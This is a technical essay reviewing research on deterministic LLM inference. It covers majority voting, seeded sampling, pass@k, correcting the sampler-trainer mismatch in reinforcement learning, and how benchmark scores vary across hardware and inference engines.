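They tested this with BESSTIE, a collection of Google reviews and Reddit comments in Australian, Indian and British English. The models classified each text by sentiment or as sarcastic or not, with four or eight labelled examples in the prompt. The benchmark came out in late 2024, after the open models' training data ended, so those models are unlikely to have memorised the labels. A vote over 16 samples beat greedy decoding by 8 to 22 percentage points for most models.

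Voting helped most when a model was moderately unsure. It helped little when the model nearly always gave the same label or spread its answers almost evenly. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. For example, the chart of accuracy against the number of samples still has "Placeholder" in its caption.

The experiment also doesn't test the claim about scale. It compares decoding methods within each model and never traces accuracy against model size. The paper does give the approximate largest gain from voting for three pairs of models from the same family, in percentage points:

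| Model | Sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6 | 13 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 14 | 17 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 17 | 10 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 7 | 7 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 8 | 8 |

The smaller model gained more in three of the six comparisons. In those three, greedy decoding understated the smaller model more than the larger one, which would make the gap between them look bigger. The other three fit the claim that greedy decoding hides a jump, but for the two Mixtral models the difference is only about one point.

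### Voting over several reasoning paths

The argument is more convincing for multi-step problems, where a method called self-consistency samples several complete solutions and returns the most common final answer.

Suppose a model can start a problem in four ways. It chooses each of the first three with probability 0.2, and they all lead to the right answer. It chooses the fourth with probability 0.4, and that one leads to a wrong answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable start, so it is wrong every time, although the model reaches the right answer in 60 percent of samples. A majority vote over nine samples is right 73 percent of the time, and with more samples it approaches 100 percent.

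Voting favours the most common answer, right or wrong. If a model answers a question correctly in 40 percent of samples and all the wrong samples give the same answer, a vote over nine samples is right only 27 percent of the time, which is worse than a single sample. If the wrong samples scatter over many answers, the right one will usually win. Joshi and colleagues suggest that voting can approach certainty when the chance of success is between 0.3 and 0.7, but with two possible labels, as in their sarcasm test, that chance has to be above 0.5.

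Their reasoning experiment doesn't use a vote. They sampled up to 32 solutions to each of 1,000 problems from the mathematics sets GSM8K and SVAMP and from StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In the main results, a problem counted as solved if any of 16 solutions reached the right answer. By that standard, the model with the 40 percent pass rate solves its question 99.97 percent of the time, even where a vote would usually fail. Random guessing would do about as well on StrategyQA, because each question has only two possible answers.

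The paper's table shows accuracy rising from 67 to 82 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, from 62 to 73 percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 64 to 72 percent for Mixtral-8×7B. The caption calls these "simulated values", so they can't count as measurements. They also don't fit together well, because a 15-point gain for DeepSeek means that sampling corrected at least 45 percent of the answers it got wrong with greedy decoding, but the table gives 31 percent. Averaging over three benchmarks might explain part of the difference.

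The 2023 self-consistency work that Joshi and colleagues cite found large gains on GSM8K from a real vote, so the case for voting doesn't depend on this table.

### Sampling with recorded seeds

None of these experiments compares a deterministic engine with an ordinary one, so they are evidence against greedy decoding and single samples, not against bitwise determinism.

An evaluator with a deterministic engine can ask the question that the model answers correctly 40 percent of the time 20 times at temperature 0.7, using seeds 1 to 20. If 8 answers are right, the estimate is as good as one from 20 unrepeatable samples. Running the same seeds on the same setup next month will produce the same 20 answers, so the evaluator can examine the 12 wrong ones. The evaluator can also still take a vote over the 20 answers. SGLang's documentation recommends seeded sampling for training methods that need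 "multiple diverse but reproducible responses".

Joshi and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the kind of deterministic inference that batch-invariant kernels promote, but Thinking Machines Lab was concerned with the numerical noise that remains after random sampling is turned off. Removing that noise does not deprive an evaluator of useful variety.

The two sides are closer on evaluation than the paper's subtitle suggests, with its claim that deterministic inference "kills". Joshi and colleagues recommend fixed decoding settings, sample counts and random seeds, and repeating those seeded runs exactly requires a batch-invariant engine. They are right that stable frequencies don't require identical text, but identical text doesn't harm the frequencies either, as long as the evaluator uses enough seeds.

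### The risks of a fixed output

Seeds don't answer every objection, because people may misuse them. When a second run with the same settings is certain to repeat the first, a team can easily decide it's a waste of money and stop at one run per prompt. Default settings add to the problem. SGLang uses the seed 42 unless the user chooses another, so someone who turns on deterministic mode and sends the 40 percent question 20 times without changing the seed will get the same answer every time, and may record a pass rate of 0 or 100 percent.

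A team can also overfit to a fixed set of outputs. For example, a team might try 20 wordings of a prompt on 100 questions, with one answer per question, when every wording has a true pass rate of 40 percent. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If luck is roughly independent from one wording to the next, the best of the 20 will score about 49 percent on average. On an ordinary server, the winner would probably score around 40 percent in a second run at the same temperature, and the team would see its mistake, but on a deterministic server with the same seeds, the winner would score 49 percent again.

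New seeds would solve this problem, but not the one GLUE had. Models exploited patterns in its fixed set of questions, and sampling more answers to the same questions would not have revealed that. GLUE's history is therefore a better argument for new and reworded questions than for random sampling.

A deterministic server can also make a score look more precise than it is. Getting 49.0 percent on every run confirms only that the software works. The score still rests on one draw per question, and its standard error is still 5 points. On an ordinary server, the score changes between runs, which gives at least some warning of this uncertainty. A team using a deterministic server has to change the seeds itself and report how much the score varies.

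Joshi and colleagues extend the argument to safety, where a single greedy run can miss a rare harmful answer.

### Variety in creative work and repeated attempts

Some users want varied answers, such as a novelist who asks for ten opening lines. Greedy decoding can also make a single long text worse, because it tends to produce repetitive text. Joshi and colleagues support this by citing "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration", the 2020 paper that introduced nucleus sampling, which found that sampled text came closer to human writing in both variety and quality. Seeded sampling gives the novelist just as much variety, and lets her recover a line she forgot to save.

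More recent evidence comes from hard problems, where a user can make many attempts and keep one that works. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time therefore has a 92 percent chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts.

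*Blind Spots* (October 2026) measured this on tasks that a model does by typing commands into a terminal. Each model attempted every task 32 times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment, and an automatic check graded the results. On one of the two benchmarks, the small model Tmax-9B solved 55.1 percent of tasks on a single attempt and 84.0 percent at least once in 32 attempts. The larger GLM-5.2 went from 72.8 to 92.0 percent. Another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 43 percentage points. The small models could evidently do many tasks that they usually failed. A user benefits only if something, such as a program's tests or a proof checker, can pick out the successful attempt.

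Deterministic methods can also produce useful variety. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) looked at the questions that four open models failed to solve in any of six seeded samples. Six deterministic attempts, varied by a technique called grafting, solved between 10 and 29 percent of these questions, while a single greedy answer solved at most 9 percent. Another six random samples would have solved some of them too. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail six times in a row 53 percent of the time, and after those failures it still has a 47 percent chance of solving the question in six more attempts. The researchers still recommend sampling and majority voting for ordinary use, and offer grafting only as a way to find questions that sampling has wrongly marked as too hard.

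Random draws also don't guarantee variety. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (Lamont, Walder and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions across a text instead of writing from left to right. Independent samples from these models were often nearly the same answer, and a small change to the sampling process that made them differ more improved pass@k. Diffusion models often use a fixed rule, based on the model's confidence, to decide which positions to fill in next. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) reports that adding randomness to that choice, as well as to the choice of tokens, produced more varied answers and raised pass@k when $k$ was large.

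Training can also reduce variety. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores groups of sampled answers against each other. On MATH500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions), the trained version had a clearly lower pass@k than the original, even for fairly small $k$. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, it stayed ahead until about 16 attempts. The researchers suggest that the loss of variety shows up later there because programming tasks accept many solutions. They also found that a different way of sampling from the original model kept its variety and almost always beat both versions when given more than one attempt. These differences would remain even if an engine reproduced every token exactly.

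## The case for correcting the mismatch in training instead of removing it

An evaluator can deal with varying outputs by fixing the random draws or taking more samples. A team using reinforcement learning can also correct for the variation afterwards. The sampler records the probability it gave each token it chose, and the trainer computes its own probability for the same token. Where the two differ, the team can adjust the training update without changing either system.

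Supporters of this approach argue that exact agreement slows down sampling, that training works without it, and that fast training systems need a correction in any case because their samplers run on slightly old weights.

### Learning from sampled responses

The sampler writes several responses to each prompt, and a program or another model gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO and similar methods subtract the group's average from each reward before the trainer updates the weights. If one of four responses is correct, it counts as +0.75 and the others as −0.25 each, so the update favours the correct one.

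Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the trainer assigns to a complete response $y$, and $R(y)$ its reward. The trainer tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of $p(y)R(y)$ over all possible responses. The gradient of this sum with respect to the weights $\theta$ is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p(y)R(y) = \sum_y p(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y)\big]$$

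The first step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log p(y)$, called the score, is the direction of change in the weights that raises the log probability of $y$ fastest.

The trainer can't sum over every possible text, so it averages $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y)$ over the responses it has. This average estimates the policy gradient only if each response is sampled with probability $p(y)$, so the method assumes that the samples come from the current policy. If the sampler produces responses with probabilities $q(y)$ instead, the average estimates a different quantity.

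Suppose a question has two one-token answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives A 0.6. If the only adjustable weight is the gap between the two logits, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging over the sampler's answers gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the update is 20 percent too large.

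### Disagreement at equal weights

The sampler writes one token at a time, while the trainer processes a finished response in parallel, so their kernels receive inputs of different shapes. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) explain in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that this can change the order of addition even when both systems use the same kernels. A difference in number precision or a bug in either system can widen the mismatch between them.

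Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem in a blog post, *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with vLLM as the sampler and FSDP, a PyTorch training system, as the trainer. The sampler gave certain tokens a probability of 1 while the trainer gave them 0, although both had the same weights. The researchers suspected vLLM, so they changed it to report the probabilities it had sampled from and to compute its last layer in 32-bit numbers. These changes narrowed the gap but did not close it, according to a later lecture by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*. The largest differences grew with response length and with how differently the two systems split the model across GPUs.

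The gap is much wider in mixture-of-experts models. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two systems' log probabilities at 6,000 points in generated text. In an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model, only 0.003 percent of candidate tokens differed by more than 0.5, a factor of about 1.6 in probability. In a mixture-of-experts model from the same family, 9.87 percent did. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to different experts, and the two systems chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the model's 24 layers. They agreed in every layer at only 8 percent of the points. Even at those points, the differences were about three times as spread out as in the ordinary model, so the choice of experts at the current token can't fully explain the gap.

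### The importance ratio

The classical remedy is importance sampling, which gives more weight to responses that the sampler produces too rarely and less to those it produces too often. The importance ratio of a token, and of a whole response, is

$$r_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}, \qquad r(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \prod_t r_t$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, including the prompt. Multiplying each response's contribution by $r(y)$ makes the sampler's probability cancel:

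$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[r(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y)\big]$$

In the two-answer example, A's ratio is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5, which gives the correct 0.25.

Many systems weight each token by its own ratio $r_t$ instead of weighting the whole response. Yu and colleagues note that this corrects the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not how often the sampler produces that text. The ratio for the whole response corrects both but becomes unstable as responses get longer.

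Suppose the two systems' log probabilities differ on each token by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, or roughly 1 percent of the probability. The errors add up along the response, so their total has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ tokens, which is 0.64 for 4,096 tokens and 1.81 for 32,768. For the longer response, a total error one standard deviation above average multiplies the ratio by about 6.

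A few responses with very large ratios can dominate an update. The effective sample size measures how much of the batch still contributes, and Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for a training library, defines it for weights $w$ as

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]}$$

When the total error is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the effective share of samples is $\exp(-\sigma^2)$, which is about 66 percent at 4,096 tokens and 4 percent at 32,768. A batch of 1,024 of the longer responses would have an effective sample size of about 39.

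Real errors are less regular. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming the Tail* that the bound on a token's log-probability error scales with $1-p$, where $p$ here is the token's probability, so tokens the model is almost sure of add very little. But errors that lean in the same direction add up in proportion to $T$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

Correction ratios for single tokens can also add noise. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact token-level correction raised the upper bound on the gradient's squared error to more than 20 times its uncorrected value. Nearly all of the variance came from tokens with ratios above 1. Yao and colleagues also warn in their lecture that uncapped ratios amplify noise and can crash a training run.

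### Capping large ratios

Truncated importance sampling limits the effect of large values of $r$ by replacing $r$ with $\min(r, C)$, where $C$ is a fixed cap, often 2. The sampler saves its probability for each chosen token, and the trainer divides its own probability for that token by the saved one to get $r$. The trainer then multiplies the token's part of the update by $\min(r, C)$.

The cap leaves a bias against tokens that the sampler produces too rarely. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the sampler gives it 0.001. The token appears on average once in 1,000 draws when it should appear 10 times. Weighting it by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 10, would correct for this exactly. A cap of 2 gives the token a fifth of the influence it should have.

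Yao and colleagues found that truncation improved training for the 32-billion-parameter model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the two systems disagreed less, it didn't always help but did no harm. They also report that the mismatch may be negligible on easy tasks, such as grade-school math for a 32-billion-parameter model. Of several corrections compared on grade-school math with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, only truncation worked consistently.

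### Rejecting outlying samples

A second method gives samples with extreme ratios a weight of zero. Masked importance sampling keeps the exact ratio up to the cap and drops samples whose ratio is above it. IcePop, which Ant Group (2025) developed, drops tokens whose ratio is either too high or too low. Ant Group lists GLM 5 and ERNIE-4.5-VL among the models that have used it.

Other versions reject whole responses. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four failed attempts to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with software tools over several turns. The gradients suddenly exploded and the models collapsed, whether the trainer used each batch of responses for one update or split it across several. The usual fixes did not help, so the team tried correcting the mismatch. One of its remedies drops responses based on the geometric mean of their token ratios,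 which, unlike the product, doesn't automatically become more extreme as a response gets longer. Liu and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted this method.

Rejection leaves a larger bias than truncation because rejected samples contribute nothing to the update. In the compounding example, with 32,768 tokens and a cap of 2 on the whole-response ratio, only about 10 percent of responses exceed the cap, but they carry about 70 percent of the total weight. Rejection discards all of that weight, while truncation keeps enough of it to retain half of the total. At 4,096 tokens, about 8 percent of responses exceed the cap and carry 22 percent of the weight. A team training on very long responses therefore gets little of the exact correction that was the reason for using the ratio.

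### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin, of the cloud company Together AI, avoid ratios. They start from a case where there is nothing to learn because every response earns a reward of 1. If the samples come from the trainer's own policy, the average update is zero. In the two-answer example, where the trainer gives A a probability of 0.5 and the sampler gives it 0.6, the average update is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1, which pushes the trainer towards A.

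If the sampler stayed at 0.6, the push would stop when the trainer reached 0.6. But the sampler then receives the trainer's new weights, and if its rounding still favours A, it ends up above the trainer again. The push continues even though A is no better than B. Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. Drift explains why models can learn safely from text by a completely different model, which stays fixed, but sometimes collapse when they learn from a slightly inaccurate copy of themselves, which changes as the trainer does.

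For one token, write $s$ for its score and $\bar{s}$ for the average score under the sampler. The average update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar{s}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to which rewards. If A alone earns a reward, the uncorrected update of 0.30 consists of 0.06 of drift and 0.24 of signal. Score centering subtracts $\bar{s}$ from every score, which removes the drift exactly and leaves 0.24, compared with a true gradient of 0.25. Some bias remains because the covariance still reflects the sampler's frequencies, and this bias grows as the two policies move apart.

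Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, reduces drift but doesn't remove it. After a promising start to a response, the expected reward is above the group's average, so the trainer still moves towards the sampler there. After a mistake, the expected reward is below the average, so the trainer moves away from the sampler.

Calculating $\bar{s}$ exactly would require the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each step. Marek and Ryabinin estimate that these probabilities would take up about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. They save only the probabilities of the 128 most probable tokens at each step and use the trainer's rescaled probabilities for the rest. Training times stayed within 1 percent of those for the other methods.

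They tested the method by training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on math problems while storing the sampler's numbers with fewer and fewer bits, a technique called quantization. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58 percent accuracy on the training problems. When they also cut the sampler's cache to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps and masking failed later. Score centering still reached 52 percent and truncation 51 percent. In the harshest setting, which used 8-bit integers and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30 percent, truncation reached 12 percent, and every other method stayed below 5 percent.

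When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering did less well on its own, and combining it with truncation or masking worked best.

These tests are deliberately extreme because Marek and Ryabinin struggled to find natural conditions severe enough to reveal differences between the best methods within a few GPU hours. They argue that drift accumulates, so a mild mismatch could cause the same failures in a much longer run. That is plausible, but they inferred it from short runs with a large mismatch. Teams with an ordinary mismatch may find it more useful that several corrections did equally well.

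### A comparison under ordinary mismatch

Yu and colleagues compared corrections without deliberately making the mismatch worse. They argue that a fixed cap on the importance ratio treats uncertain tokens unfairly. Suppose the trainer's odds on a token are twice the sampler's. If the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.99, the ratio is only 1.01, but if it gives 0.1, the ratio is 1.9. The same disagreement in odds produces a large ratio only when the model is unsure, so a fixed cap mainly reduces the influence of uncertain tokens.

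Their method, calibrated importance sampling, caps the ratio of the odds instead. For a token with probability $p$, this caps the ordinary ratio at $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, apart from a small adjustment for nearly certain tokens. The cap is 3.07 when $p$ is 0.1 and 1.23 when $p$ is 0.9.

The researchers trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and tested them on five sets of math problems. The table gives each method's average accuracy, in percent, over three training runs.

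| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncation | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Rejection of whole responses | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| 16-bit FP16 numbers | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

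Calibrated importance sampling had the highest average for every model, but it led the next-best method by less than one point each time. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.25 to 0.73 points, and three runs are too few to settle differences this small. The benefit of some correction is clearer for Qwen1.5-MoE, where the best methods more than doubled the improvement from training.

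A badly chosen correction can do more damage than the mismatch. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 for Qwen1.5-MoE reduced average accuracy to 8.9 percent, far below that of the untrained model. Adding a lower limit to the calibrated weights reduced it to 6.0 percent. Teams that correct the mismatch therefore have to test their correction settings. If the two systems agree exactly, the ratio is always 1 and there are no such settings to tune.

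Corrections can also hide software bugs. A ratio compensates at least partly for a bug, as it does for rounding, so training may continue with the bug in place. This concern is close to He's complaint about engineers who dismiss small numerical differences. A team can reduce the risk by monitoring the ratios and investigating tokens with large ones, such as those to which one of Yao and colleagues' two systems gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

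### Smaller updates

Some researchers think the mismatch is partly a symptom of unstable training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 math problems. Accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the gap between the two systems' log probabilities rose sharply. The researchers then tried several kinds of importance sampling. Truncating token ratios prevented the collapse, but most of the others only delayed it, and the eventual collapse was more complete than with no correction. Switching from the usual BF16 number format to FP16, which stores more significant digits, did not prevent the collapse.

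Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small. If the mismatch were just a fixed amount of rounding error, the learning rate should not affect it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where small numerical errors have bigger effects.

They also give a mathematical reason for smaller steps. The expected progress from an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the penalty from noise grows with the square of the learning rate. Dividing the learning rate by 10 therefore cuts progress about 10-fold but the noise penalty 100-fold.

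A low learning rate wastes time early on, when training is still stable, so the researchers looked for a warning sign. The average response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, and they used this jump as the sign. Under their assumptions, the gradient error is at most a constant times $T^2$, where $T$ is the response length. Tripling the length raises this upper limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

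Their scheduler halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, but 250 steps only postponed it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, whose responses lengthened earlier, 160 steps worked best. For each model, the best interval was about 1.8 times the step at which responses grew longer. The researchers propose this ratio as a general rule, but they tested it on only two models from one family, trained on one dataset.

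The study makes a good case for trying a lower learning rate before rebuilding the inference engine. Its evidence on cause and effect is weaker because noise and mismatch rose together. The mismatch could have started the collapse, made it worse or resulted from it.

### Fast sampling and old weights

The practical argument for correcting the mismatch is that it allows faster sampling. Sampling took about 70 percent of the training time in Yao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter setup, so a quantized sampler that ran twice as fast would cut the whole job to 65 percent of its original time. Quantization widens the mismatch, and without a correction it made their models worse. With truncation as the correction, a quantized sampler matched the results of a 16-bit sampler that also used truncation and did better than an uncorrected 16-bit sampler.

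Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *QeRL* that quantization noise can even help training. They train small add-on weights on top of a 4-bit model, and say the noise makes the model's token probabilities more even, so it tries a wider range of responses and is more likely to find good ones. They also add extra noise, which they gradually reduce during training. This supports training with low-precision numbers, but it is weaker evidence for tolerating mismatch. QeRL uses the same 4-bit base model for sampling and training, so the quantization noise is common to both and doesn't make them disagree.

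Asynchronous training also saves time because the trainer doesn't have to wait for every response in a batch before it updates the weights. In a synchronous system, if 63 responses take five minutes and the last takes an hour, most of the hardware sits idle for 55 minutes. The delays are worse with agents, because some tasks finish in minutes and others run for hours or even days. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Efficient Asynchronous RL Post-Training via Staleness-Constrained Rollout Coordination*, describe a trend towards running sampling, scoring and training on separate machines at the same time. An undated blog post, *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, puts the gain at two to three times the throughput, though a single blog post is weak evidence.

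Asynchronous training causes policy lag, the part of the mismatch that arises because the sampler uses older weights than the trainer. A long response may even contain tokens from several versions of the model. Batch-invariant kernels cannot remove this part of the mismatch because the weights are different. A team that trains asynchronously therefore needs an algorithm that can handle off-policy samples even if its arithmetic is perfect, and the same importance ratio can correct for both rounding differences and lag. The documentation of verl, a widely used training library, presents importance sampling as a way to use older samples.

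Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, made the lag large on purpose. Their method, OAPL, rewards the trainer for good responses but penalises it for moving too far from the sampler. For each response it minimises

$$\Big(\beta \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} - \big(R(y) - V\big)\Big)^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $V$ is a baseline that the trainer estimates from the rewards in the group. The best solution makes $p(y)$ proportional to $q(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$. If the sampler answers correctly 40 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the trainer's target is 64 percent. A difference between $p$ and $q$ is thus part of what the method aims for, and the formula for the target holds whichever policy wrote the responses. The loss uses the sampler's recorded probabilities but doesn't weight the samples by the importance ratio.

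The researchers used OAPL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition math, giving the sampler new weights only every 50 updates. OAPL outperformed GRPO with importance sampling on all three sets of test problems, although GRPO's samples were never more than one update old. OAPL training also remained stable with a lag of 100 updates.

For programming, Ritter and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model and a lag of about 400 updates. Their model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 sampled responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, or roughly 580,000 if the shorter responses from early in its training are counted as half. Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four OAPL checkpoints, which favours their method a little. They also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published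 accuracy of 60.6 percent.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can succeed without samples from the current policy. It doesn't show that ordinary GRPO would work with such old samples, because OAPL changed the training objective as well as the lag. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* offers some theoretical support for training on other policies' samples more generally. It derives a simple algorithm related to GRPO without assuming anything about which policy produced the samples, and recommends limiting how far each update moves the policy and choosing the training data more actively. OAPL's penalty and the lower learning rate that Zhang and colleagues recommend both limit the updates.

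## Does determinism make benchmark scores comparable?

Benchmarks are a good place to test these approaches, because many groups run the same questions on the same models and publish their scores. Two scores are comparable if the difference between them comes from the models and not from how each group ran the test. A deterministic engine lets a group reproduce its own score, but it doesn't guarantee that a second group will get the same score on other machines, or that either score is a good estimate of what the model can do.

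### One model on twelve setups

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a score varies when only the hardware and batch size change. They ran four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in vLLM with greedy decoding. Each model answered the same questions on 12 setups, covering every combination of GPU type (two Nvidia models), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the four were reasoning models, which write out long workings before answering.

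The researchers repeated the test in three number formats. BF16, the usual one, keeps 7 bits for the fractional digits of a number, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. Rounding errors are therefore about 65,000 times smaller in FP32 than in BF16. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
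|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 is less alarming given that this set of competition math problems has only 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation is just under three questions. A model with an independent 50% chance of getting each question right would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the tested model's score varied by about one point.

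Reasoning models varied more partly because they write more. Their limit was 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the other two models, so they had more chances to reach a near-tie, where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. Their ties were also closer. Where two answers to the same question split, the first setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the second gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. More than 90 percent of the Qwen reasoning model's MATH500 answers differed somewhere across the 12 setups in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

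FP32 reduces the variation caused by changes in batch size, number of GPUs and type of GPU, because it makes rounding errors smaller. Batch-invariant kernels deal only with batch size. A second laboratory often has different GPUs, or a different number of them, so FP32 is more useful for comparing scores between laboratories, although it roughly doubles memory use and running time.

### Repeatable scores that differ between engines

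Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the hardware fixed and compared five inference engines with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. Every engine ran the same weights in FP16 on one H100 GPU, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. They repeated each test with 12 seeds, but seeds have no effect on greedy decoding, so these were in practice 12 reruns.

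With no other requests in the batch, most engines running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got exactly the same score every time on the math, science and coding benchmarks, but the scores differed between engines. Each score in the table was the same in all 12 runs.

| Software | GSM8K (math), percent | GPQA (science), percent |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47 | 33.33 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 31.82 |
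| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 35.86 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 27.27 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 31.31 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 33.84 |

Repeating a run checks for variation within one setup but can't reveal an error that the setup makes every time. This is the main weakness in the argument that determinism makes scores comparable. A team using Ollama and a team using transformers could each rerun its test a dozen times, find no variation, and still publish scores 16.6 points apart.

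The totals also don't show every difference. Ollama's answers differed from the reference on 27 percent of the GSM8K questions, or more than 360 of 1,319, but some of those changes cancelled out in the score.

Rankings held up better than scores. Pape and colleagues ranked their five models with each engine on each of four benchmarks, and 19 of the 20 rankings matched the reference. In the exception, LMDeploy put the DeepSeek model ahead of Qwen3 4B on GPQA by one question out of 198, while transformers had put Qwen3 4B ahead by five. The overall agreement is therefore reassuring only for models that are further apart, and developers often compare models as close as these two.

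### Default settings and rounding

Most of the 16.6 points came from Ollama's prompt handling and sampling settings, not from rounding. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker before each prompt, even though the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty by default, which makes the model less likely to choose tokens it has already used. This penalty is poorly suited to math because a solution has to keep using the same numbers. Turning it off raised the score by 11.67 points.

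Pape and colleagues tested these two changes separately. The two gains add up to 19 points, which is more than the gap, so they must partly overlap if Ollama's corrected score is close to the others.

LMDeploy had added the same marker for this model, and removing it raised LMDeploy's score from 73.54 to 78.24. The reference and the four engines other than Ollama then scored within 0.23 points of each other, or three questions out of 1,319.

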